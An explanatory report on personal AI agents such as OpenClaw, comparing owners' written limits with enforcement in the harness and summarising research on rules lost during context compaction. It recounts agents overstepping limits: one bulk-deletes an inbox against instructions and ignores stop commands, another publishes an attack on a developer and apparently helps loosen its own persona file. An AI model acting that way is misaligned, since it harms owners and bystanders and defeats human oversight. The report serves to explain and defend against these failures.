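# Keeping a personal AI agent within its owner's limits: written instructions and enforcement in the tools

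## What a personal agent is and where its owner's limits can be placed

A personal agent is an AI model that acts on behalf of one person, its owner, through that person's accounts and devices. It can read the owner's mail and files, send messages, keep a calendar and run programs on the owner's computer. Owners want limits because an agent with access to their mailbox can mistakenly send or delete an email, whereas a chatbot's mistake would only be poor advice about it.

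An owner can set a limit in two ways. A written limit exists only as text that tells the model what it may not do. With an enforced limit, ordinary software outside the model refuses or pauses the action, whatever the model has decided.

The most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the owner's own machine, and the owner talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 220,000 installations and describes connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the owner's files. The owner picks an AI model from a supplier such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenClaw gives the model broad means to act. Deni Ellis Béchard, who set up an agent for the Scientific American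 article *OpenClaw*, forwarded it some voice memos and asked only for transcripts. The agent downloaded and installed transcription software, then saved the transcripts to a document on his desktop.

### The agent loop

An owner with an overfull inbox might write to the agent, "Look through my inbox and suggest what to delete, but delete nothing until I tell you."

The message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a harness as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow, and gives OpenClaw as an example. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model can see when it decides on its next step. OpenClaw's *Context* page lists a system prompt (standing text with rules and a list of tools), some files from the owner's workspace, the conversation so far, the results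 of earlier actions and any attachments. The owner's message is therefore only one part of the context. In a sample breakdown on the same page, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the technical definitions of the tools take up about 8,000 more.

The harness sends all this to the model, which generates a reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. There, the reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, with the name of a tool and the details that tool needs. In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The model responds by calling a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. For the inbox, the first call would probably request a list of recent messages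 from a mail tool.

At this point nothing has touched the mailbox. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a request, and other code performs the operation. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness does not execute a tool call that the model prints as ordinary text in its reply, even if the call is complete. The harness can prompt the model once to make the request again through the proper channel, and if the model prints text a second time, the owner sees a failure. The harness also does not run a call that was left unfinished because the model reached its output limit.

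When a call is acceptable, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The context now includes the list of messages, so the model can ask to open some of them or stop and write its suggestions. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens. The owner may see only the question and the final answer.

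The loop can also start without a request from anyone. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, written at a Northeastern University lab that runs several of these agents, describes "heartbeats", which wake an agent roughly every half hour so that it can check email or look over a calendar. If the agent deletes something while its owner is asleep, the owner can't notice and object.

Every round makes the context longer. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so everything the model has read stays in the prompt and counts against the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the window of the company's flagship models at up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but years of mail can exceed that.

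Before the window overflows, the harness replaces older parts of the context with a short summary, a process called compaction. In the procedure Anthropic describes, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation so far, replaces the history with the summary and then sends the held message. OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact and summarises older ones. Anthropic warns that compaction "may drop details". In these systems, memory is a separate set of notes stored on disk, which the harness or the model can load into a later context.

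### One instruction in two places

"Delete nothing until I tell you" can act at two different points in this loop.

As a written limit, the rule against deleting messages is just the sentence the owner typed. The harness puts it in the context, and any effect it has comes while the model generates the next step. With the sentence and the list of messages both in context, the model should write suggestions and make no delete call. Written limits have an advantage because the model can interpret them. The owner wrote "delete", but a capable model will probably understand that moving four hundred messages to a bin that empties itself after a month is also ruled out, without the owner having to think of that case in advance.

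The harness passes the owner's written instruction against deleting to the model as text, but does not enforce it. If the model requests a deletion anyway, the harness will run it as long as the request is well formed, the tool exists, and nothing else blocks it.

On the agent's ordinary runs, OpenClaw's harness places safety text in the context. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes this text as "advisory", meaning that it guides the model's behaviour but does not enforce policy. Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, likewise says that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in the prompt shape only what the model tries to do.

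An enforced limit is a check that runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the call is executed. In OpenClaw, the check can be placed in a hook named `before_tool_call`. A hook is a point at which the harness runs extra code, and the code at this one can inspect the tool call and its details. If the code returns `block: true`, the harness does not run the call, even if other code later returns `block: false`. For the inbox, the check would let the agent list and read messages but would stop any deletion the owner had not approved. It would do so even if the model had misread the instruction, lost it in a compaction, or concluded that the owner wouldn't mind.

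Claude Code runs several such checks in sequence. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, hooks run first when the model requests a tool, and the deny and ask rules still apply even if a hook returns "allow". The harness checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad prohibition therefore overrides a narrow permission, which is safer but can surprise someone who expected to make an exception.

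Software can also enforce limits earlier, while the harness is assembling the context. If a Claude Code user denies an entire tool by name, the harness removes it from the context, so the model never sees it. A narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks only matching calls. On setups that support it, OpenClaw similarly lets add-on code remove tools from the list for a single turn. An owner could use this for the inbox by withholding the delete tool until they have approved the agent's suggestions. The agent could still read everything and write its list.

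A check like this covers only the actions that pass through it. OpenClaw agents can run arbitrary commands on the owner's machine, so a rule on the mail tool's delete function doesn't stop a command that reaches the mailbox another way. A rule can also miss commands within a single tool because of its wording. In an example from Anthropic's manual, a rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a program can reach, applies to Codex's own shell tool but not to tools from outside suppliers, which need their own guardrails.

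An approval check also works only if someone switches it on. The OpenClaw developers say in their security guidance that, on a personal installation with one trusted owner, commands run on the host machine without approval prompts unless the owner tightens the settings. They call this a deliberate choice for convenience. If the owner writes a careful instruction but leaves the settings unchanged, no approval check backs it up for those commands.

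### Bans, conditions and standards of judgement

How well each method works depends a good deal on what the owner wants, and owners want at least three different things.

A ban rules something out altogether, such as emailing anyone outside the family. Software can enforce this ban well because the call to send an email contains the recipient's address, which the harness can compare with a list. Someone has to write the list and decide whether a brother-in-law's work account belongs on it, but the comparison then requires no judgment. By default, an agent may be able to send messages to more places than its owner expects. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with access to the message tool can send across different conversations and chat services until the owner configures a restriction.

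A condition, such as "ask before sending", permits an action once something else has happened. The inbox instruction is a condition too, since the owner does want messages deleted eventually. The difficulty with conditions is settling who decides whether they have been met. If the agent suggests two hundred deletions and the owner replies "looks about right", a model under a written limit has to judge whether that was permission or only a comment on the list. An enforced limit can tie permission to an event that software can detect, such as a press of the approve button in OpenClaw's approval system. A vague remark in the chat then doesn't authorise the deletions, but the owner has to press the button.

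Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? An owner can answer both fairly directly with bans and conditions. But some of what an owner cares about falls outside both questions. "Do not embarrass me" is a standard of judgement, and no field in a tool call corresponds to it. An email has a recipient, a subject and a body, but whether a joke in the body is embarrassing depends on who will read it, how well they know the owner and perhaps what has happened between them recently. The model can judge the draft in light of whatever it has learned about these circumstances. A software rule could search the draft for swear words, but it would miss most of what the owner had in mind and would hold up some friendly messages.

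For a standard like this, the owner relies mainly on the written limit, and the enforced alternatives are substitutes. The owner can turn the standard into a condition (show me every message before it goes out), which applies the owner's own good judgement but takes the owner's time. A second model can also do the checking, as in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a classifier reviews proposed actions in the user's place and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This check counts as an enforced limit because it is outside the acting model and can stop a call. However, it still depends on one model's interpretation of a situation, and it is less predictable than a comparison between two addresses.

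The developers recommend combining written instructions with enforcement in the tools. Anthropic's manual suggests describing acceptable web addresses in Claude Code's instruction file and adding a rule or hook that enforces the description. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, which deals with hostile text planted in material the agent reads, advises treating a strong model as the first and cheapest layer of protection. It recommends hard enforcement for anything whose consequences the owner "would not accept on a bad day". By that test, a limit on permanently deleting mail should be enforced, while written instructions may be enough for the tone of a note to a friend.

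In the inbox example, each method also makes up for something the other lacks. If the owner relies on the sentence alone, a single mistaken delete call goes through. The check would hold that call for the owner's approval, but without the sentence the model has no instruction to hold back. It may then propose one deletion after another, and the owner, who wanted a list to read, gets a string of approval requests.

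## Limits written in prompts, persona files and memory files

An instruction typed in chat, such as "delete nothing until I tell you", sets a limit for one conversation. To apply in later conversations, it has to be in a file that OpenClaw's harness will give to the model again. Each agent has a workspace, a folder of plain text files that includes `AGENTS.md` for working rules, `SOUL.md` for the agent's persona, `USER.md` for the owner's preferences and `MEMORY.md` for facts and decisions worth keeping. The agent also keeps a dated note for each day.

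Any of these files can hold a written limit, but some reach the model only in certain conversations, and the agent can rewrite all of them.

### When the model sees each text

The table follows OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* as of November 2026. The details about sub-agents, extra sessions that an agent starts to handle part of a task, date from May.

| Place | When the text is in the context | Can the agent rewrite it? |
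|---|---|---|
| Chat message | From the next model call until compaction or a new session | No, but compaction can replace it with a summary |
| `AGENTS.md` | Every session, including sub-agents' | Yes |
| `SOUL.md` | Every session except sub-agents' | Yes, but it should tell the owner |
| `USER.md` | Every session except sub-agents', up to 4,000 characters | Yes, without asking |
| `MEMORY.md` | Private sessions with the owner | Yes, in private sessions |
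| Daily notes | Mostly when the agent searches for them or opens them | Yes |

The owner can edit all the files in a text editor or in OpenClaw's settings panel.

A chat message is the quickest way to set a limit, but it can arrive too late. If the agent is busy, the harness either adds the message after the tool calls already requested have finished or holds it until the turn ends, depending on a setting that OpenClaw described in May 2026. If an owner types "don't email the landlord" just after the model has requested that email, the message won't stop it.

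`AGENTS.md` is the safest file for a rule that should always apply, because sub-agents receive it. In May, OpenClaw's harness gave them only `AGENTS.md` and a file of notes about tools. If a rule against contacting a former employer was in `USER.md`, a sub-agent would not have received it unless the main agent passed it on.

`MEMORY.md` isn't loaded in group chats, so that private facts don't leak to strangers, but this means any limits stored there aren't loaded either. For example, if `MEMORY.md` contains a note never to mention the owner's job search, the agent won't see that note in a group chat. It could still come across the job search in the owner's mail and mention it.

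A limit is easiest to lose in the daily notes. Under the default instructions, an agent told to "remember this" should update the daily note "or relevant file". The harness doesn't normally put daily notes in the context, although it can add recent ones when the owner starts a new session with a reset command. So if an owner says "remember, never reply to recruiters", the agent may confirm the limit, but the model may not see it the following week. A scheduled job should move lasting preferences into `USER.md` every few days, but the model has to recognise the limit as a lasting preference.

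Long files cause a similar problem because the harness shortens them in the prompt. In November the default limit was 20,000 characters per file, up from 12,000 in May, with a lower limit for `USER.md`. The full file stays on disk, but the model can't see a rule in the missing part unless it opens the file. An owner can check for this with `/context list`, which compares each file's size with the amount that went into the prompt.

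Earlier in the year, agents had to fetch more of this text themselves. Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw* describes a setup from February in which the harness supplied `AGENTS.md` on every turn, and the agent then opened `SOUL.md`, `MEMORY.md` and the daily notes, following instructions in `AGENTS.md`. The page isn't entirely consistent, since elsewhere it describes `SOUL.md` as already in the context when the agent wakes. An optional instruction file that OpenClaw offered in May also required the agent to read its persona, preference and memory files before responding. With that arrangement, a limit in `SOUL.md` works only if the model first follows the written instruction to open the file.

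By May the harness was supplying these files itself. OpenClaw's pages from that month are inconsistent about whether it did so on every turn or only on the first turn of a session. *Workspace Structure*, an independent reading of the source code, describes a cache that prevents the harness from reading a file twice within one turn, which suggests that the harness checks the files again on each new turn. If so, an owner who corrects a rule during a session doesn't need to start a new one.

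### How the agent can change its own limits

In the November version of the *AGENTS.md template*, which a new workspace starts with, OpenClaw's developers tell the agent to update `AGENTS.md` when it learns a lesson and to record its mistakes so that it doesn't repeat them. They also let it revise `USER.md` and `MEMORY.md` without asking.

If an agent writes its owner's correction into `AGENTS.md`, the correction becomes a standing rule. This is useful to an owner who would never open a settings panel. For example, Mira, an agent at Bau Lab, at first sent unsolicited emails to everyone in the lab, before someone told it to stop. An agent could record an instruction like that in the file.

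The agent can also record the wrong rule. An owner might say "fine, just send it this time", and the agent might note a general preference for sending without showing drafts. The owner would see little sign of the mistake in `USER.md`. In October the template had the agent date each preference and mark old ones as superseded. By November it had the agent replace the old entry and keep any useful history in the daily notes, because everything in `USER.md` counts towards the 4,000-character limit. If someone has been saving versions with git, a program that tracks changes to files, the owner can still compare them. OpenClaw sets up git in new workspaces if the machine has it.

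The default text of `SOUL.md` invites the agent to develop the file as it learns "who you are", with a request to tell the user about changes. That request is only a written limit. OpenClaw protects some of its enforcement settings more strongly. The tool that an agent uses to edit OpenClaw's configuration blocks changes to the settings that control command approval.

### How the default rules changed in 2026

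Many owners probably rely on the template and never write a full set of rules. The template's wording on outbound messages changed considerably during the year.

The July version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* allowed the agent to read files, search the web and check calendars freely. The agent had to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, or doing anything else that "leaves the machine", and whenever it was uncertain. A short list of firm rules ended with "When in doubt, ask."

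By November the agent could freely do anything the user had asked for, including sending messages, emails and posts on the user's behalf. It had to ask only before public or outbound actions that the user had not requested. The instructions now required it to confirm destructive commands only if the user hadn't asked for them, and they no longer included "When in doubt, ask."

The persona file changed to match. In July, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* instructed the agent to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public. The November version says "Do what you're asked, fully" and still calls for a check before outbound actions that nobody requested.

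The new wording removes some pointless questions, such as whether to send the message when the owner has written "tell Priya I can't make dinner". A model might reasonably have treated that request as permission under the July text too, so the change may make less practical difference than it appears to. But the agent now has to judge how far a request extends. An owner who writes "sort out my electricity bill" may or may not have asked for an email disputing last month's charge. The July text had a plain rule about emails that covered this case, but under the November text the answer depends on how the model interprets "sort out", and the template no longer includes a general instruction to ask when unsure.

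The change came between 8 July and 12 October, by which time a copy of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* had the new text. In its September release notes, OpenClaw mentions more direct default guidance for the agent in new workspaces. That fits the timing, but the line doesn't identify the passage or give a reason for the change. The developers may have wanted fewer redundant confirmations, though this is a guess.

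Owners who already had a workspace may not have received the new rules, because OpenClaw's setup command can restore missing files but doesn't overwrite existing ones. Two people running the same release can therefore have agents with different instructions about email, even if neither person wrote any of them.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposal for a small speed improvement to the library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping" and accused him of a prejudice that was hurting the project. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

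The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's account and the agent's persona file. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his article.

The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. It had instructions to look for bugs, submit fixes, answer comments and blog frequently about its work, which let the operator follow its progress without getting messages from it.

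The operator supervised the agent very little. The operator described sending it replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator offered Shambaugh an apology if the experiment had harmed him. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator did not explain why.

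The persona file contained no instruction to attack anyone. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions, push back, call things out, support free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. An agent playing this role could easily treat a rejected proposal as a fight to win. The file also included restraints. It listed "charm over cruelty" and, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", instructed the agent not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information. Most readers would think the attack broke the first half of that rule.

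MJ Rathbun's file set no limit on publishing. It didn't require the agent to ask before posting in public or forbid it to write about named people, and it contained no guidance on what to do after a rejection. Its one rule was followed by a statement that everything else was "fair game". OpenClaw's July persona template included an instruction to ask when in doubt before acting externally, but it is several months newer than the case, so the difference doesn't show that anyone deleted such a line from MJ Rathbun's file.

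An instruction to ask might not have been enough, because the operator's chat messages told the agent not to ask. The November template would also have left room for doubt, because the operator had requested frequent blog posts and replies to comments, and a model could have treated the attack as something the operator had asked for. A narrower rule, such as "never publish anything about a named person without showing me first", would have left much less to interpret. In its persona guide, OpenClaw recommends keeping operating rules in `AGENTS.md` and using `SOUL.md` for voice and style, so this rule would belong in `AGENTS.md`.

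It is unclear how much the persona file contributed, partly because outsiders cannot verify the operator's story. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent. He noted that its blog posts, comments and code submissions came in a continuous 59-hour stretch, and that it researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have by hand. He thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

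It is also unclear who wrote the persona. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text. The operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added. Like OpenClaw's default, the file contained an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added others. If he is right, the agent helped loosen its own limits with little supervision from its owner.

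### What written limits do well

A written limit takes almost no effort to set. The owner needs no programming skill and can change the rule as soon as it proves too strict. The rule takes up space in the context as long as it is in use.

A written instruction can also cover cases that nobody listed, as with the inbox rule. The November template forbids sharing private data with people or services the user didn't ask for. That rule applies to a chat service the owner connects next year and to a medical detail in an otherwise harmless attachment.

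Written limits can include exceptions that depend on meaning. By default, the template says the agent should stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent, so the agent has to judge whether a message from the owner's sister is urgent. The template also limits the agent to sharing only what is intended for a particular audience. An owner who asks the agent to tell colleagues about Thursday's absence probably doesn't want them to know it is for a hospital appointment.

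A written instruction can also steer the agent towards a better action, while a simple block only stops a bad one. The template tells the agent to prefer `trash`, which moves files to a bin, over `rm`, which deletes them outright. An agent that follows this advice still clears the files away, but the owner can recover any it removed by mistake.

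## How an instruction is lost when the conversation is summarised

When the harness compacts a long conversation into a summary, the summary may leave out a limit that the owner typed in the chat. The agent can then carry on with the job without that limit.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. The same routine had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she pointed it at her personal inbox. Willison (2026) quotes her telling the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and adding "don't action until I tell you to".

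The agent began deleting and archiving messages in bulk without showing Yue a list. It used terminal commands, which a rule on a mail tool would not have caught. Yue posted a screenshot showing the commands with the agent's comments beside them. One comment described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that wasn't on the agent's keep list. Another was a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

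Yue was watching on her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. Other users told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop".

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The agent said it had trashed or archived "hundreds" of emails.

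That figure comes from an exchange after the event, which The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces. Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction. It replied that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that she was right to be upset. It said it had now saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute, and promised that the mistake wouldn't happen again. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks on the test inbox.

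The new rule was an improvement because it was in `MEMORY.md`, which survives compaction. But it was still a written limit, and nothing in the software had changed to stop the next delete command.

### What is known about the cause

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction as a result. This fits how OpenClaw compacts a conversation. Her instruction was older than all the mail the agent had read, so it would have been in the part the harness summarised. Her explanation also accounts for the weeks without trouble, since a small inbox may never fill the context window. If so, her trial had only tested the agent while the instruction was still in its context.

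No one has independently confirmed this explanation. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue "believes" the volume of mail triggered compaction, and AI Incident Database also attributes the explanation to her. The Daily Star states it as fact, citing only her posts. The summary itself would largely settle the question. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the harness saves each summary in the session transcript and keeps the full conversation on disk. Yue could therefore probably have looked it up, but the posts that Willison quotes don't include it.

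The agent's claim to remember the instruction is weak evidence against Yue's explanation. Her question restated the instruction, so it was back in the context when the model answered, and a model can write a convincing confession from the question alone.

It is also possible that the summary kept the instruction and the model broke it anyway, or that the summary reduced it to something vaguer, such as "the user wants old mail cleared out". By default, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files before a compaction, but it is not known whether that reminder ran in Yue's session or, if it did, what the agent saved.

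Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation by rebuilding the situation. They filled a simulated mailbox with 460 messages, most of them from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, and connected it to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked the agent to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the mailbox held about 157,000. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from deleting messages anyway.

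Before the conversation was summarised, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. In one session that the researchers reproduce, the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in two of those 25 (8 per cent), compared with 37 per cent of the sessions where the instruction was missing. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 saved checkpoints, each with five different ways of telling the agent to continue, so the instruction survived in only about five separate summaries. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't show what happened on her machine.

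### Why a summary keeps the task and loses the rule

Compaction is meant to let the agent continue working, so the model that writes the summary concentrates on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. An agent can continue clearing out an inbox without knowing that it needs approval. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rules disappear first because the agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to do the task correctly.

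The agent can also recover most of what a summary omits about the task. If the summary doesn't mention a newsletter, the agent can list the inbox again and find it. Yue's instruction existed only in the chat, so the agent could have recovered it only by searching the old transcript.

Salle and colleagues found this pattern in 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, then checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work, and 37 per cent of those about what the agent should leave alone. "Don't action until I tell you to" is the kind of instruction that was lost most often.

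Telling a model to keep the rules in its summary doesn't reliably preserve them. In another of the group's tests, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. When writing summaries, the models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule did not return. Results varied considerably between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out all three rules in 80 per cent of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never left out all three and omitted about half a rule on average.

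The cheating began before the first compaction, so the researchers don't blame it on the lost rules. They suggest that the cheating could instead have caused the loss, since a model already breaking a rule may be less likely to write it into a summary.

An owner may get no warning that a rule has disappeared, because the agent can keep doing its work about as well without it. Salle and colleagues found no measurable link between task scores and how early the harness compacted the conversation for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

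How often a rule disappears depends heavily on the test. In the real coding sessions, summaries kept 81 per cent of all instructions. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that the summarising methods they tested kept only 17 per cent of them on average. Part of the gap is probably because many of their conversations were stitched together from unrelated sessions, they mostly used smaller models that anyone can download, and they didn't count requests about what to build, which survive well. When they used rules that already existed in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 29 per cent.

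Their experiments also show what makes a rule more likely to survive:

- **Length.** With 10,000 tokens of agent work to summarise, the better methods kept about 90 per cent of the rules. With 100,000 tokens they kept far fewer, because the summary stayed roughly the same size.
- **Position.** One method kept 36 per cent of rules from the first message, 57 per cent from the middle of the conversation and 80 per cent from the last message before compaction. Owners usually state their limits at the start, which is the worst place.
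- **Emphasis.** Adding "This is an important constraint" raised the same method's rate from 24 to 38 per cent.
- **Repetition.** Stating a rule up to ten times helped, but by about 30 repetitions the benefit had levelled off.

Careful wording and an occasional reminder can therefore make an owner's instruction more likely to stay in the summary. But even an emphatic rule disappeared more often than not in these tests, and most people won't repeat an instruction ten times.

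### How often agents break a missing rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often a missing rule does harm, since a model may behave well without it. Each test session begins with a message that sets a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work then fills up the context, and a request arrives that the model can't fulfil without breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request contains all the necessary details, so the model has no reason to refuse for lack of information. Ordinary code then checks the tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

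Chen ran nine tasks on seven models, three times each under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. While the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke it most often, at 59 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 41, Qwen3.6-27B at 30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 19. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke it in 4 per cent of episodes, and GLM-5.1 never did.

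For comparison, models that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47 per cent of the time. DeepSeek took it 37 per cent of the time without the rule and 59 per cent after the conversation was summarised. Chen concludes that summarising a rule can be worse than never stating it, because the summary presents the request as ordinary unfinished work. That could be right, but each DeepSeek figure comes from just 27 episodes, and the difference between them is six episodes.

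Violations depended on whether the summary still contained the rule, which a separate model judged for five of the seven models. The violation rate was 0 per cent when the summary kept the rule and 38 per cent when it did not. These figures include episodes from the paper's security tests, but a recheck of 81 compacted episodes by three judges gave almost the same result, 0 and 40 per cent.

This comparison alone could have another explanation, because the tasks whose rules are hardest to summarise may also be those in which the model is most likely to break them anyway. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back. The model also followed the rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't explain the violations, at least at that fairly modest length.

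Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points in the five of nine tasks whose rules were specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. In the other four tasks, which involved general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse many requests that would break such norms, so they don't depend on a reminder in the context.

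This is a problem for owners because most personal limits resemble the organisation-specific rules. Deleting old newsletters is a normal, helpful task for an email assistant. It was wrong in Yue's case only because she had asked to approve it first, and her message was the one place the model could get that instruction.

### The rule's location and the model that writes the summary

Chen also gave three models the same rules in different places. Compaction added no violations when a rule was in the system prompt, which the harness did not summarise. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and by 33 when it arrived in a tool's output.

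For an OpenClaw owner, this favours putting an instruction in `AGENTS.md` rather than in a chat message, provided the harness supplies the file again after each compaction. `MEMORY.md` should be as safe as any other text in the system prompt if the harness puts it there. In Bau Lab's February setup, however, the agent opened the file itself, so its contents entered the conversation as a tool result and compaction could leave them out of the summary.

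The model that writes the summary also affects how often the rule is broken. Chen had three models write summaries, then gave each summary to each model to act on. This test used only the organisation-specific rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, and each figure is based on 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
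| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM never broke the rule after compaction in the main test, but it did so in about half the episodes when given DeepSeek's summaries. Its good record apparently came from writing summaries that kept the rule. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser and not the acting model goes a little too far, because violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33 to 93 per cent depending on which model acted.

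Settings in the harness also affect the outcome. When Chen cut the permitted length of the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. The violation rate rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 per cent after four rounds. Cutting off the oldest messages was the worst of the four methods Chen compared, with violations in 38 per cent of episodes. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations, because that turn contained the rule. This would have helped Yue only if her instruction had opened the conversation, but the agent was already working on other accounts when she gave it.

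To see whether the problem was specific to the test harness, Chen repeated the experiment with software that developers use to build agents. DeepSeek broke the rule in 65 per cent of runs in LangGraph with a summarising step, and in 95 per cent with LangMem's ready-made summariser. GLM broke it in 70 per cent of runs with LangMem's summariser, although it had done well with its own summaries. AutoGen's buffer keeps only recent messages, so it dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 runs. The effect clearly isn't specific to the test harness, though each setup had only 20 runs and OpenClaw was not among the frameworks tested.

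### Rules that fade or change while still in the context

A long conversation can weaken a rule even without being summarised. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that models stop reliably following prohibitions even when the text is still in the conversation, but continue to follow requirements to do something. In the experiment, a model reads a file with eight formatting rules, works through a software fault over as many as 25 turns, and then writes a report that tests all eight rules.

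Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest result. It obeyed a rule against bullet points in 73 per cent of reports at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage's explanation is that a requirement leaves a visible example in each reply for the model to copy, whereas a prohibition leaves no such example and has to compete with a growing amount of other text.

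The evidence is narrower than the title suggests. Gamage tested 12 models but had results for individual rules from only four, one of which, Gemma 4 31B, broke hardly any. Most of the decline in compliance came from the bullet-point rule. Mistral still avoided the word "however" at turn 25, while Qwen 3.5 usually failed to end its replies with a required fixed tag. A model's earlier mistakes also stayed in the conversation, where it could imitate them.

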